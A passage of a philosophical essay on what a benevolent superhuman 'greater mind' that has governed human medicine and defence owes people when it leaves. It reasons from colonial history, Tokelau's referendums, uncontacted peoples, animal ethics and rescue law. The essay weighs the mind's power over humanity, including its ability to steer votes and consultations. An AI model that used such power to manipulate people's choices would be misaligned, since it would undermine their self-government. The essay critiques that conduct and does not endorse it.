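In 1885 King Leopold II of Belgium took control of the Congo, after presenting his plans as a humanitarian project that would end the slave trade there. His agents took hostages and cut off hands to make people collect rubber, and historians think millions died. The Congo was an extreme case, but colonial governments commonly claimed to rule for their subjects' benefit.

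A kind ruler and a greedy one would both claim to be kind, so people learn almost nothing from the claim. They can learn more from actions a greedy ruler would be unlikely to take, such as training successors or leaving when asked. Even these are weak evidence about a greater mind, which could tolerate a lot of inconvenience to win people's trust.

Leopold was lying, but Mill apparently believed that British rule was good for Indians, so sincerity isn't enough either. The belief was convenient for Mill because his career, like those of many colonial officials, depended on the people he ruled not being ready to rule themselves.

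European colonisers falsely claimed to be naturally superior to the people they conquered. They had better weapons and more ships, but they weren't more intelligent. A greater mind really would understand more than the people it governed, and if it were benevolent, it would have no reason to exploit them for goods such as rubber. Colonial rule is therefore weak evidence of how well such a mind would govern. But it does give people a good reason not to take a powerful stranger's word for its own benevolence, and the mind should expect them to be suspicious even if it deserves their trust.

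### What changed at independence

Mishra (2026) reports for the UN's news service that more than 80 former colonies, with about 750 million people, have become independent since 1945. Before they did, people argued about whether independence would help or harm the colonies. Frederick Lugard, a British colonial governor, stressed the benefits of European rule, while the Indian politician Dadabhai Naoroji accused Britain of draining India's wealth. Both sides expected independence to make a great difference.

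The political scientists Lee and Paine tested this on countries that became independent of western European powers between 1945 and 1989 (*What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?*, 2017; later version, *What Were the Consequences of Decolonization?*, 2019). They compared each country before and after independence, and adjusted for changes that affected all the countries in the same year so that a worldwide boom, for example, wouldn't look like a benefit of independence.

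Lee and Paine measured democracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The average country's score nearly doubled in the last five years of colonial rule, from 0.151 to 0.295, then slipped to 0.276 over the ten years after independence. Most of the gain came in a period of autonomy, when local leaders ran their country's internal affairs but the colonial power still controlled defence and foreign policy. Lee and Paine think that colonisers deliberately promoted elections as they prepared to leave.

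A study of former colonies found no systematic change in income, government revenue or civil war after independence, though some of its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain or loss. Outcomes differed enormously between countries. The partition of India in 1947 killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, while Botswana became one of the fastest-growing economies in the world after independence in 1966.

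Here too, whether independence appears to have slowed growth depends on the baseline. *Decolonization and Economic Growth*, a study of sub-Saharan Africa, found that newly independent countries grew more slowly than those that had become independent earlier, but no more slowly than those that were still colonies. As Lee and Paine make clear, their study can't show what Africa would have been like if Europeans had never ruled it.

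The results are only slightly reassuring for people who expect disaster when a powerful ruler leaves. When the British governor of Ghana went home, the teachers, nurses, clerks and farmers stayed, and most had already been doing that work. In the fifty-year example, the mind treats the patients, so losing it would be more like losing all the nurses than losing the governor.

The democracy scores are more useful. In most of these countries, local people took over internal affairs before the colonisers left, and democracy didn't collapse in the decade after independence. This counts somewhat against Mill's fear about freedom received from others. But *British colonialism and democracy* (Lee and Paine, 2019) found that former British colonies were considerably more democratic than other countries immediately after independence, and that the difference had largely gone by the end of the Cold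 War.

### Tokelau votes twice

Few colonies have voted on whether their rulers should go, but Tokelau, three small atolls about 500 kilometres north of Samoa, has done so twice. New Zealand has administered it since 1926. In *Against the wind*, the anthropologist Antony Hooper (2006) writes that Tokelauans told UN visitors in the 1970s that they felt no colonial oppression and wanted development more than a new political status. In his account, the push for self-government came mainly from the UN's decolonisation committee and from New Zealand, which wanted to stop looking like a colonial power.

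Under the proposal, Tokelau would govern itself "in free association" with New Zealand rather than become completely independent. A treaty would preserve New Zealand citizenship, financial support, disaster relief and defence. Tokelau could conduct its own foreign relations and could later choose a different status. New Zealand would therefore have given up authority while promising to go on helping.

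Tokelau's leaders agreed that the change should need more than two-thirds of the valid votes, so that a result in favour would be beyond dispute. Support fell short of that threshold in both referendums.

| | February 2006 | October 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid votes | 581 | 692 |
| Votes for self-government | 349 (60%) | 446 (64%) |
| Votes needed | 388 | 462 |
| Shortfall | 39 | 16 |

The 2007 figures come from UN News' *Tokelau narrowly rejects self-government option in UN-supervised ballot*. A clear majority wanted self-government but fell short of the required two-thirds. The threshold had defenders, including the UN's representative, Robert Aisi, who called it reasonable given what was at stake, according to PacLII's *Tokelau votes to stay with NZ*. But if the question had been whether Tokelau should remain a territory, with the same threshold, only 36% of voters would have supported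 it. Neither side could reach two-thirds, so whoever chose the default determined the outcome.

A vote about a greater mind could easily end the same way. If 60% want it to leave but leaving requires two-thirds, it stays, and most people live under a power they voted to remove. If staying requires two-thirds, it leaves, and 40% lose care they wanted to keep. A high threshold makes most sense for a step that people can't undo, which is a reason to require a large majority before the mind destroys its own power, but not before it stops deciding the defence budget.

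Hooper found that many Tokelauans weren't sure what self-government was for. One acting leader had asked in 2004 whether it would feed their children. An old woman on a late-night radio programme thought it could benefit only people with government jobs. Others worried that they wouldn't be able to go back, or pointed to nearby Niue, which had become self-governing in 1974 and then lost much of its population to New Zealand. Hooper first thought that about 30% of eligible people had boycotted the 2006 vote by not registering, but he withdrew this in a postscript because a new census showed that many of them had left the islands. The more than 6,000 people of Tokelauan descent already living in New Zealand had no vote.

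These voters wanted to keep a useful relationship and could see from their neighbours what the alternative was like, so it is hard to call them servile. People deciding whether to send a greater mind away would have no example like Niue to look at, and they could not follow the mind the way Tokelauans can follow their relatives to Auckland.

Tokelau's reliance on New Zealand has since become less comfortable. Fishing brought in about 46% of Tokelau's annual budget, according to *New Zealand closes down Tokelau self-governance* (2026), a report from the Pacific Islands News Association (PINA). Most of this came from a scheme in which Pacific countries sell fishing days to foreign boats. In February 2026 the other members expelled Tokelau. Tawanakoro (2026), in *Tokelau loses more than 60% of fishing revenue after PNA expulsion*, found no clear official reason, but according to minutes of a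 November 2025 meeting, New Zealand's position had left Tokelau unable to operate as it used to. PINA described New Zealand as quietly resuming colonial government. New Zealand denies this and says Tokelau still manages its offshore fisheries, according to PINA's *Tokelau fisheries row* (2026).

If the critics are right, the voters kept a patron whose later decisions cost them most of their independent income. Pettit would recognise the problem, because Tokelau's leaders had run their own budget for years, but partly with another government's permission. Defenders of the relationship can point out that New Zealand has budgeted NZ$138 million for Tokelau between 2024 and 2027, although this includes nothing for the lost revenue.

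In 2022 Tokelau decided to settle its status by 2025/26, according to Matauala's *Independence*. Its leader, Alapati Tavite, says in PMN's *Committee to decide whether referendum will go ahead for Tokelau's governance future* that Tokelau can't remain as it is. He told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that it might choose something other than the standard options of independence, free association and integration. He wants people to understand the choices before they decide whether to vote again.

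### Peoples who keep away

Uncontacted peoples, who avoid regular contact with outsiders, can't compare offers as Tokelauans could. Most of them live in the Amazon, and many probably descend from people who fled slavery and massacre during the rubber boom of the late 19th century. They usually know about outsiders and have good reasons to avoid them.

Survival International, which campaigns for the rights of indigenous peoples, thinks outsiders should never initiate contact with isolated peoples, and that governments should protect their land and let them choose whether to make contact. Brazil adopted a no-contact policy in 1987, after its attempts to attract isolated groups had led to many deaths. In an October 2025 report, Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries and warned that half of them could disappear within ten years, with logging, mining and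 farming among the main threats. The threats are real, but the forecast comes from a campaigning organisation, and nobody can count hidden people precisely.

The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill took the opposite view in a 2015 editorial in *Science*, "Protecting isolated tribes". They argued that governments can't keep loggers, miners and missionaries out forever, and that very small groups are unlikely to survive on their own in the long run. Without a plan, they warned, contact will happen by accident, with no doctor present. They preferred that governments plan it, with translators and a medical team who would stay for more than a year. They also reported that people who had left isolation often said that fear had kept them there, and that they had wanted tools and peaceful dealings with their neighbours.

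Contact has killed many people. In Peru, about half of the Nahua died within a few years of their first sustained contact with outsiders in 1984. In another 2015 paper, Walker, Lisa Sattenspiel and Hill collected records of 117 epidemics among 59 indigenous societies in and around the Amazon. These killed more than 11,000 people between 1875 and 2008, and measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of the deaths. Death rates fell over the decades and as societies spent longer in peaceful contact. The figures give Survival International evidence that contact is deadly and Walker and Hill evidence that it has become less so.

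Much of the disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose that accidental contact would kill 50 people in a village of 100, and planned contact would kill 5. If the chance of accidental contact is *p*, leaving the village alone leads to 50*p* expected deaths, which is more than 5 whenever *p* is above 10%. But *p* depends partly on the government, which can lower it by keeping loggers out and may try less hard to do so once contact is official policy. The figure of 5 also assumes that the medical team stays when money runs short.

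The calculation leaves out what the villagers want, and outsiders can't ask them without making contact, which they may not want. Sometimes the answer is clear anyway. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Indian Ocean, shoot arrows at visitors. In 1880 a British officer took an elderly couple and four children from the island. The couple soon died, and he sent the children home with presents. The Sentinelese refuse contact, although they have never heard of vaccines and so don't know everything they are refusing.

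Some isolated peoples ask for contact. In 2014 a small group came out of the forest near Brazil's border with Peru and reported that outsiders had attacked them. The group caught influenza, and a medical team treated them. A rule that let only isolated peoples initiate contact would have allowed this help.

A greater mind that had never intervened would face the same difficulty about consent, because it couldn't ask people whether they wanted to know about it without telling them. But it could listen to what they were already asking for, such as cures for cancer. The medical case against contact doesn't apply to it, because it wouldn't carry diseases like measles that could kill half the population. Its arrival might do very different kinds of harm, such as discouraging human scientists.

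Leaving a people alone also takes work. The Sentinelese have kept their island partly because India's navy and coastguard patrol the waters around it. The main danger to isolated peoples comes from other members of the societies that promise to respect them. If there were several greater minds, a benevolent one that wanted humans to run their own affairs might have to keep the others away. Humans would then depend on a guard they couldn't control, even if it never came to their planet.

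### Wildebeest and frogs

Humans are the greater minds in their dealings with wild animals. They could vaccinate, feed or treat many more animals than they do, but they mostly leave them alone. Philosophers disagree about whether this is respect or neglect.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that people should treat pets and farm animals as fellow citizens, and wild animals as sovereign communities with a right to their territory and way of life. On their view, a community can be sovereign without political institutions if it has an interest in running its own life and is able to do so. Wild animals meet this standard because they find food, avoid danger and raise their young without human help. People may therefore not colonise their land or manage it like a zoo, but may help in ways that leave the community to run itself, for example by stopping a meteor from hitting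 a wilderness. This is very close to the exception Russell made for his disappearing machines.

Clare Palmer, in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), thinks that whether people have a duty to help animals depends on what people have already done to them. She compares two events. In 2007 about 10,000 wildebeest drowned while crossing a river in Kenya, and hardly anyone thought that bystanders had a duty to save them. A few months later, inspectors found more than a hundred neglected horses on an English farm, and almost everyone agreed that they needed rescuing. Both groups of animals could suffer, but people had made only the horses dependent, by breeding them and fencing them in. Palmer thinks people have a duty to help animals they have made vulnerable or dependent, including wild animals whose home they have destroyed. Otherwise they may help but don't have to.

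If Palmer's view applied to greater minds, one that had never intervened would owe people no help, while the mind in the fifty-year example would owe them a great deal. The first implication is hard to accept, because someone who passes Singer's pond has to wade in even though they did nothing to put the child there. Palmer is writing about wild animals, so her view fits a greater mind only if its relation to people is like ours to wildebeest.

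Oscar Horta rejects the idea that wild animals generally do well on their own. Many species have enormous numbers of offspring, almost all of which die young. Suppose a frog lays 2,000 eggs a year for three years. If the number of frogs stays the same, on average only 2 of the 6,000 eggs become adults. The other 5,998 die, often by starving or being eaten. Nobody knows whether a tadpole can suffer, or how early that begins, but if even a small share of such animals can, nature contains a vast amount of suffering. In a 2013 reply to *Zoopolis*, Horta compares wild animal communities to failed states, because other countries wouldn't stay out of a country where nearly every child died just to respect its sovereignty.

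Donaldson and Kymlicka don't think that predation and hunger show wild animals to be incompetent, because the animals' ways of life have developed around them. They also fear that people would make things worse by intervening. In 1958 China set out to exterminate sparrows because they ate grain, and the insects that the sparrows had been eating then damaged the crops. Better knowledge would weaken this objection. Switzerland began putting out bait containing rabies vaccine for foxes in 1978, and its foxes no longer have rabies. The vaccination was mainly meant to protect people and their animals, but it also saved foxes from rabies without anyone having to control how they lived.

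McMahan goes furthest, arguing in "The Meat Eaters", a 2010 newspaper essay, that people would have a strong reason to gradually replace predators with plant-eating species if they could do it without causing more harm than good. He accepts that they can't do this safely now. He replies to the objection that it would be playing God by saying that people already drive species to extinction, usually with much less thought.

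Most of the disagreement between Horta and *Zoopolis* would look different if it were about people. One child in 27 dies before the age of five, which is dreadful but far below the death rate of 5,998 in 6,000 for frogs. Horta's comparison with a failed state therefore gives a greater mind much less reason to take charge of humanity than it gives people to take charge of frogs. The argument in *Zoopolis* also fits people better than animals in one way, because people value running their own affairs and can explain why.

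The biggest difference is that animals can't ask for help or turn it down. A fox eats the bait without knowing what is in it, so anyone who wants to help foxes has to guess what is good for them. A greater mind doesn't need to guess whether parents want a malaria vaccine, because it can offer one and they can accept or refuse. This makes the case for offering help stronger than it is with animals, and the case for imposing it weaker.

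The ability to object matters most for McMahan's proposal to replace predators with plant-eaters. A greater mind might see human aggression much as he sees predation, as a cause of suffering that it could breed out in a few generations. But people, unlike wolves, could object, and a mind that went ahead anyway would be changing them against their will, as Williamson's humanoids did to Sledge.

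## What a benevolent mind would owe those it leaves

In Palmer's example, people have a duty to the neglected horses because they bred the horses and fenced them in. A greater mind that has treated the sick for fifty years is in a similar position. Although it didn't make its patients ill, its presence is the reason many of them have no other doctor.

A benevolent mind's duty of rescue would be the same if it had arrived yesterday, so that duty doesn't explain why the mind should give notice before leaving, or why its old patients should come before needier strangers on another planet. Philosophers call duties to particular people, based on a relationship or a shared history, special obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* notes that outsiders can ask why other people should get more just because they have such a relationship. The people on Earth might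 answer that the mind made them depend on it, that they made the mind, or that it has been their doctor.

### Help that people come to need

Created dependence is need that arises because people came to rely on someone's help. Some philosophers would say that it creates no obligation by itself, because they think special obligations come only from commitments people choose to make, such as promises and contracts. On this view, a mind that had made no such commitment would be free to leave.

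The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that these obligations really come from vulnerability. He says you have a special responsibility to protect people to the extent that they are especially vulnerable to your choices. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, a blog post about the book, quotes his claim that such responsibilities "both precede and constrain any bargain" between the parties.

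For Goodin, the helper's ability matters as well as the victim's need. *The Vulnerability Principle*, from the same blog, gives the example of a passenger who stops breathing on a plane. The responsibility falls mainly on people who know how to revive him, such as a doctor or a flight attendant. A greater mind is like the only doctor on every plane, even if it has never treated anyone. A child with leukaemia is just as vulnerable to a mind that only watches from orbit as to the mind that served for fifty years. Goodin's principle therefore gives both minds much the same duties, and adds little to Singer's argument.

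*Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* suggests that Goodin overstates his case and that most special obligations have several sources. This seems right for a greater mind. The child's vulnerability explains why somebody should help her, but the mind can't leave that to whoever is nearby because of its own history.

American law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, but people who take charge of someone helpless must use reasonable care, and they are liable if they stop helping and leave that person worse off than when they took charge. In *David v. Southern Farm Bureau Casualty Insurance Co* (1960), a passer-by called Blalock offered to drive an injured man to hospital because his car was faster than the old truck that was about to take him. On the way, the man opened the door and jumped out. The Louisiana Court of Appeal decided that Blalock had been careful enough. It also quoted a rule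 that volunteers don't have to look after someone until death or complete recovery, and that they have done their duty once the person is with family, a competent doctor or a hospital.

The court contrasted Blalock with the Coast Guard, which in *United States v. Lawter* (1955) had taken over a rescue, excluded other rescuers and then negligently caused a woman's death. The mind in the fifty-year example is more like Blalock when it treats patients, because it never stopped anyone from practising medicine, but more like the Coast Guard when it disables weapons, because no country can defend another while the mind is in charge.

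A mind that only gave advice might say it had never taken charge of anyone. The South Carolina Supreme Court accepted a similar defence in *Carson v. Adgar* (1997). A man who had spent the day drinking with his employer, a friend, got out of the car on a dark highway and refused to get back in. The employer drove off for a few minutes to let him calm down, and a truck killed him. The court held that the employer had not taken charge of the man, because the two had been socialising and the employer had never undertaken to look after him. Similarly, a mind that people consulted about their holidays would owe them very little when it left.

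Lawyers also disagree about the baseline. According to LawShelf's *Aid In Emergency*, some American states make rescuers finish what they start, while others let them stop as long as the victim is no worse off than without help. In LawShelf's example, Edge breaks both legs on a pavement where passers-by can see him. Bono drags him into an empty building, goes for help and then gives up. Bono hasn't worsened Edge's injuries, but he has made it much less likely that anyone else will find him. Waisman (2024), in *Making Things Worse, Failing to Make Things Better*, argues that careless volunteers should generally be liable only if they increased the danger, with an exception for rescuers who act in bad faith in an emergency.

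A mind that raised people's health and safety score from 50 to 90 and then left them at 60 would not be liable under Waisman's test. It would be liable only if the loss of human doctors brought the score below 50. The test is harder to apply to individuals. A woman of thirty who would never have been born without the mind can't be worse off than she would have been without it, so the test would allow the mind to leave her in the middle of an operation. It makes more sense to ask what people gave up because they had the mind's help. They gave up their medical schools, so the mind should at least help rebuild them.

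People closed those schools themselves, so the mind might say that the consequences are their own fault. In *The Endless Umbilical Cord*, Weinberg thinks that grown children's responsibility for their own problems can limit what their parents owe them but doesn't remove the obligation. The mind has a weaker excuse than a parent does, because it could foresee where fifty years of free treatment would lead, while each student who chose a different career could not.

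### What a mind might owe its makers

If people built the mind, it might owe them something, as children are supposed to owe their parents. The simplest theory treats an upbringing as a loan. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation*, this debt theory requires children to repay what their parents invested in them, even if the parents don't need it, unless the parents release them. Hardly any philosophers defend it. *Duties to Aging Parents* reports two common objections, that much of what parents provide is only their duty and that young children don't choose to receive it. The second objection also applies to the mind, since it didn't ask to be built.

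In *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?*, first published in 1979, Jane English (1992) answers "nothing". She agrees that children ought to do many things for their parents, but out of love, as friends do, rather than to repay a debt. Suppose billionaires offer to spend $200,000 on their daughter's education. English's theory implies that she should ring them on their birthdays, whereas the debt theory implies that she owes them $200,000, which they don't need.

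But friendships can end. Simon Keller objects that you can't excuse yourself from looking after your parents by saying that over the years you have taken different paths. A mind that had lost interest in people could give its makers the same excuse, and English would have to accept it.

Gratitude lasts longer than friendship, but the philosopher Fred Berger thinks it is a response to benevolence, not to benefits. If parents pay for a good school only to raise the family's social standing, their child owes them no gratitude for it. By this reasoning, a mind would owe no gratitude to a company that built it to make money or a government that built it to win a war. Some of the engineers may have meant well, but many of them would be dead after fifty years, and most people on Earth would have had nothing to do with the project.

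Keller thinks that the relationship between parent and child isn't much like any other. In his theory, children ought to give their parents a special good if

1. the parent needs it,
2. the parent has given the child special goods, and
3. the child is able to provide it.

Special goods are those that a parent can get from almost nobody but the child, or a child from almost nobody but the parent. A son's company is one, but a bag of groceries usually isn't. Nursing care can become one in a society that doesn't provide it for old people. By the same reasoning, a cure for cancer that only the mind can supply is a special good until human doctors can supply it too. If Keller's theory applied to minds and their makers, the mind would owe its makers a great deal at first and less over time.

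Brynn Welch objects that Keller ignores what parents deserve. A father who unreasonably disowned his son deserves less from him. Welch also thinks children owe no gratitude to parents who have come to treat them merely as a means to an end. This is a serious problem for anyone who builds a mind purely to be useful and expects its gratitude. Weinberg thinks parents have lifelong duties to their children because creating people exposes them to the risks of life. Makers also expose a mind to risks if it can suffer, so by her argument they might be the ones with the obligation.

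### The only doctor available

In a 1995 article, the American doctors Timothy Quill and Christine Cassel argued that not abandoning patients is one of a doctor's central obligations. They meant an open-ended commitment to care about patients and look for solutions with them throughout their illnesses, even when nobody knows what will happen. Continuing to write prescriptions would not be enough. How deep the commitment goes depends partly on what doctor and patient have been through together.

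*Act ethically when ending patient physician relationship* quotes Banja as saying that a doctor who is the only competent one reasonably available might have to keep treating a patient, however distasteful the task. He adds that this rarely happens, and that the obligation doesn't last forever because doctors eventually retire. A greater mind would be in this position with everybody at once, and it wouldn't grow old. But a doctor's retirement usually does little harm because somebody else takes over the practice. The mind could retire too if it first made sure that somebody could take over.

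Doctors choose their profession, whereas a machine's makers may simply have put it to work. According to *Professional Responsibilities*, Goodin thinks professionals' duties depend on how vulnerable their clients are and not just on a contract, so he would not accept this as an excuse. Still, the choice seems to make some difference. An alien that travelled to Earth and opened clinics has less reason to complain about these duties than a machine that never had any other job.

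| Ground of obligation | A mind that people built | An alien visitor that helped | A mind that never helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of rescue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Created dependence | Yes, if people came to rely on it | Yes | No |
| Gratitude to makers | Perhaps, if they meant well by it | No | Only if people built it |
| Duty to patients | Yes, though it may not have chosen the work | Yes | No |

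A mind that never helped has no work to hand over, but it still has obligations. *The Stranger Ethic*, another post on Goodin's theory, points out that the Good Samaritan helped without having agreed to anything. A mind that has watched people from orbit for a thousand years still owes them a malaria vaccine if it can easily provide one. It doesn't have to tell them it is leaving, because nobody has made plans that depend on its staying.

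### The terms of a decent departure

On these grounds, a mind that has long helped people has eight duties when it leaves, though the last is doubtful. Most of these duties reduce people's freedom a little, usually by prolonging the mind's influence.

| What the mind owes | Main ground | Cost to people's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | People need time to replace its help, and deserve an explanation | They live under its power for longer |
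| Consultation | People should have a say in matters that are theirs | The mind could steer their answers |
| A gradual handover | Its help displaced human skills | It influences who learns what |
| Knowledge people can use | Rescue | Almost none |
| The resources people need | The duty not to harm | None |
| Care for those who would die without it | Its duty to patients | It keeps some presence on Earth |
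| Protection from dangers it created | Responsibility for what it has done | It may have to watch people |
| Perhaps a way to call it back | People may have misjudged how well they would manage | It keeps the power to return |

How much notice a benevolent mind should give before leaving depends on what takes people longest to rebuild. Suppose 100,000 human doctors remain, none retires, and each can train ten others in ten years. There would be 1.1 million doctors after ten years and 12.1 million after twenty. If the mind taught the students itself, people could have 12 million in ten years, so they would need half as much notice.

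Long notice also gives governments time to plan wars for after the mind has gone. It could also give the mind a new kind of power, because people desperate for it to stay may offer it anything, as a town might when its only employer threatens to close the factory. The mind could avoid gaining this power by announcing at the start what would make it change its departure date, and by refusing any concessions people offered.

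A benevolent mind should consult the people it would leave, even if it can predict their answers. Asking gives them a chance to object, and they may change their minds when they hear one another. A more serious worry is that the mind could get whatever answer it wanted by choosing the wording, as it could with a patient deciding about an operation. People should therefore write the questions, run the meetings and count the votes themselves. Even then, the mind would have shaped the schools and newspapers that formed their opinions, and no procedure can completely correct for that.

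A benevolent mind would hand over medicine gradually, because newly trained doctors will make mistakes it would not have made, and some of those mistakes will harm patients. Teaching hospitals reduce the same risk by supervising students closely, which the mind could do better than anyone. It could let a student surgeon operate, and take over the moment something went wrong. The hardest step would be to stop taking over. If the mind waited until people were as good at surgery as it was, it would never leave, but the Louisiana court's rule required only a competent doctor.

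A departing mind owes people explanations and tools they can maintain, because a recipe that requires a factory only the mind can run is useless once it has left. Some of this knowledge would be dangerous. Anyone who understands how a vaccine stops a virus is closer to designing a virus that the vaccine won't stop. The mind could withhold the most dangerous parts, but people would then have to trust its judgment about what they were better off not knowing. That seems acceptable for a few weapon recipes, but not for most of biology.

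**Resources.** A mind leaving for another star may want a great deal of metal and energy. It should leave people the water and sunlight they need, even if it could use them better. John Locke thought that people could take things from nature as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others. It is hard to decide how much is enough, since people's descendants might want the whole solar system in a million years. The mind has less reason to compete for the solar system than a human settler would, because it can reach the billions of other stars in the galaxy.

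**Patients who would die.** Some people may depend on treatment that only the mind can provide, such as an implant that it adjusts every day. Abandoning them would be wrong on almost every ground in the first table, so the mind should keep treating them or find a treatment that human doctors can manage. It would also have to decide whether to accept new patients. If it kept only its existing ones, a baby born with the same disease a day after the deadline would die. The mind would owe her nothing on the ground of created dependence, because she never relied on it. But the duty of rescue covers her as much as the others, so the mind can't fairly stop accepting patients until somebody else can treat the disease.

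**Dangers it created.** Under a rule of American law that fits this case well, people whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if they did nothing wrong. Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal, in *The Paradox of Continuing Risk* (2025), found that 31 jurisdictions had adopted the rule. In a review for the online journal Jotwell, Nora Freeman Engstrom gives the example of a doctor who fitted a patient with a Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before anyone knew about its dangers. Once the dangers become clear, the doctor has to warn her.

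The rule needs a limit, because after fifty years the mind will have affected almost everything. Engstrom describes one that would help, under which the duty covers only the characteristic risks of what someone did. If Bill takes Mike to a basketball game and Mike, distracted by his team's defeat, falls down the stairs, this rule doesn't require Bill to help him, because falling downstairs isn't a characteristic risk of taking someone to a game. Bacteria that have become resistant to the mind's medicines are a characteristic risk of its work, and so are the blueprints it has left in a library. An old quarrel between two countries over a river isn't, even if it would have gone differently without the mind. Courts have seldom applied the rule outside Texas and West Virginia, so they have had little practice at making such distinctions.

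The mind can destroy its blueprints without restricting anyone, but to stop people from building a dangerous successor, it would have to keep watching them, so it would not really have left. It probably owes people a warning and some safety advice, and no more unless they ask.

The mind could easily leave people a way to call it back if they find they can't cope. One objection is that it would keep its power over them, and another is that they might never train enough doctors if they could always ring for help. Requiring people to agree on the call, and limiting the help it brings, would reduce both problems. It is doubtful that the mind owes them even that. If it has done everything else properly, people no longer depend on it, and its only remaining duty is to rescue anyone it easily can.

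### Whether a majority can let it go

Suppose that 60% of healthy people want the mind to leave, and that one person in a thousand has a disease that only the mind can treat. In a world of eight billion people, eight million have the disease. If they all vote for the mind to stay, the share of votes for it to leave falls from 60% to 59.94%, so voting does almost nothing to protect them.

A majority can release the mind from a duty only if the mind owes it to the people as a whole. On the debt theory, parents can release their own children from a debt, but if a man owes you $100, your neighbours can't vote to let him off. Similarly, a majority can end the mind's control of defence and health policy, because those are collective decisions, but it can't cancel what the mind owes a particular patient.

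Parliaments do take services away from minorities, for example by closing a rural hospital. But taxpayers fund that hospital, and even so, most people would expect the parliament to give its patients another way to get treatment. The mind's clinic costs voters no money, though they may object that it reduces their freedom, since a mind that keeps a clinic also keeps some power. That is a good reason to limit what the clinic can do, but not to close it, because the patients would die, and a mind that only adjusts implants takes very little freedom from anyone else.

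If a human government expels a foreign doctor, she hasn't abandoned her patients, because she had no choice, and the people who expelled her are now responsible for looking after them. A greater mind can't use that excuse, because no government can force it to leave. If people voted for it to leave, it could respect the vote by moving its clinic somewhere that would accept it and offering to take the patients there. A patient would then have to leave her home to keep her treatment, which is a serious loss but a much smaller one than death.

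Patients can release the mind from its duties to them. A competent adult may refuse treatment, and a man who hates living under the mind may decide to risk living without it. But Goodin claims that duties to vulnerable people constrain any bargain. A patient who agrees because the mind has threatened to leave tonight hasn't really released it, and neither has one it has persuaded, since it could persuade almost anyone. A patient's consent would mean more if he gave it to a human doctor or judge who had no stake in the answer.

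Future generations can't consent, though Goodin suggests in passing that they too are among the vulnerable. They will be born either under a power they never chose or, if the mind leaves, without its protection. The non-identity problem makes it hard for them to say that either choice made them worse off, but it is still possible to treat them badly. If one generation burned the mind's medical library to prove its independence, some of its great-grandchildren would die of curable diseases. They would gain nothing from the burning that they couldn't have had by closing the library themselves.

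This gives the mind a reason to put more weight on duties that serve future people whether they want it back or are glad it has gone. Textbooks and clean water, for example, are useful in either case. The mind's duty to future people also limits what the present majority can waive, so voters can refuse to learn from the library but have no right to ask the mind to destroy it.

### A life of its own

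None of this leaves much room for what the mind wants. Russell's machines have no projects or interests of their own, but if this mind does, people who object to living under a master should hesitate to make it serve them forever. Berger thinks that treating someone as a person means letting him "work out the plan of his life as he sees fit", and that gratitude can't require anyone to give this up. Keller agrees that children don't have to choose their careers to suit their parents.

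A benevolent mind would lose almost nothing by staying, unlike a daughter who gives up her career to nurse her father. It could help run a malaria clinic and still pursue its own aims. This weakens the apparent case for letting it leave simply because it wants to.

This argument is convincing about the clinic, but it doesn't justify everything people might ask for. The mind has no duty to run the economy when people can run it well enough themselves, to keep answering homework questions, or to be anybody's friend. It may stop doing these things out of boredom if it gives people time to adjust, just as an adult son may move out of his parents' house because he is bored there. It would need a better reason to leave during an emergency, as the son would if his mother were having a heart attack.

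If a benevolent mind has made people dependent on it, the duties this creates end once they can manage without it. The duty of rescue is more burdensome because there will always be another drowning child. A mind that can hear every call for help and answer it easily may never be entitled to ignore one. There is something oppressive about this even if each rescue takes a second, and people would probably feel the same if they had to answer their phones at any hour for a million years. But it is hard to believe that avoiding this feeling is worth a child's life.

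The mind might instead go so far away that it can't hear people call for help. Nobody blames people for moving inland, even though they will never have a chance to save anyone from drowning at sea. But we would blame a lifeguard who walked away from a crowded beach so as not to hear the swimmers. The mind is more like the person who moves inland if it has a project it can pursue only in another galaxy and has first taught people to rescue one another, but more like the lifeguard if it leaves only to escape their calls.

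Sometimes the mind will have a much better reason to go. Suppose that a civilisation near another star is dying, that it has ten times as many people as the Earth, and that the mind can't be in both places. Whether the mind has special obligations to people on Earth is then a matter of life and death. Because it made them dependent on it, they have a claim that the strangers lack, but that claim can't plausibly outweigh ten times as many lives. The mind should go, and leave as much as it can for the people it has to abandon.

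The people who built the mind also owe it something. They shouldn't threaten it or make themselves more helpless so that it will stay. If a town refused to train a new doctor so that its old one would feel too guilty to retire, it would be exploiting her conscience, and after a while she might reasonably think she owed the town less.

### The fifty-year example

When the mind in the fifty-year example announces it is leaving, it can hand some things over at once. Parliaments have gone on meeting, so they can start deciding health policy the next day, while the mind still treats the patients. Human doctors could be caring for most people after ten or twenty years. If a desert city depends on the mind's pumps, the mind has to teach the inhabitants to run the pumps or help them move.

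These duties also affect how good life will be after the mind leaves. The duty arising from created dependence requires only that the closing of the medical schools not leave people below the 50 they would have scored without the mind. Under the duty of rescue, it would be wrong to leave people at 60 if the mind could raise their score to 75 by leaving vaccines and trained midwives behind.

The job of keeping peace is harder to hand over than the job of providing medicine. A volunteer can take an injured man to a hospital, but a small country with a large and greedy neighbour may have no other protector to turn to. The mind also kept other defenders out for fifty years, as the Coast Guard kept out other rescuers, so it owes the country more than if it had merely failed to protect it. Before leaving, it should help countries form alliances and inspect one another's weapons. It could also dismantle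 the missiles it has been disabling, so that nobody could start a large war for several years. Parliaments that wanted to keep their missiles could rightly call that interference, but it might be easier to justify than controlling every country's defences for another generation while the countries learned to trust one another.

If a majority wants the mind to leave sooner, the mind should give up its control over parliaments' decisions sooner but keep looking after its patients. Suppose the youngest patient is a six-year-old girl with an implant that no human doctor understands. She might live to be ninety, so unless somebody learns to adjust the implant, some small part of the mind might have to stay for 84 years.

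## Arrangements between staying and leaving

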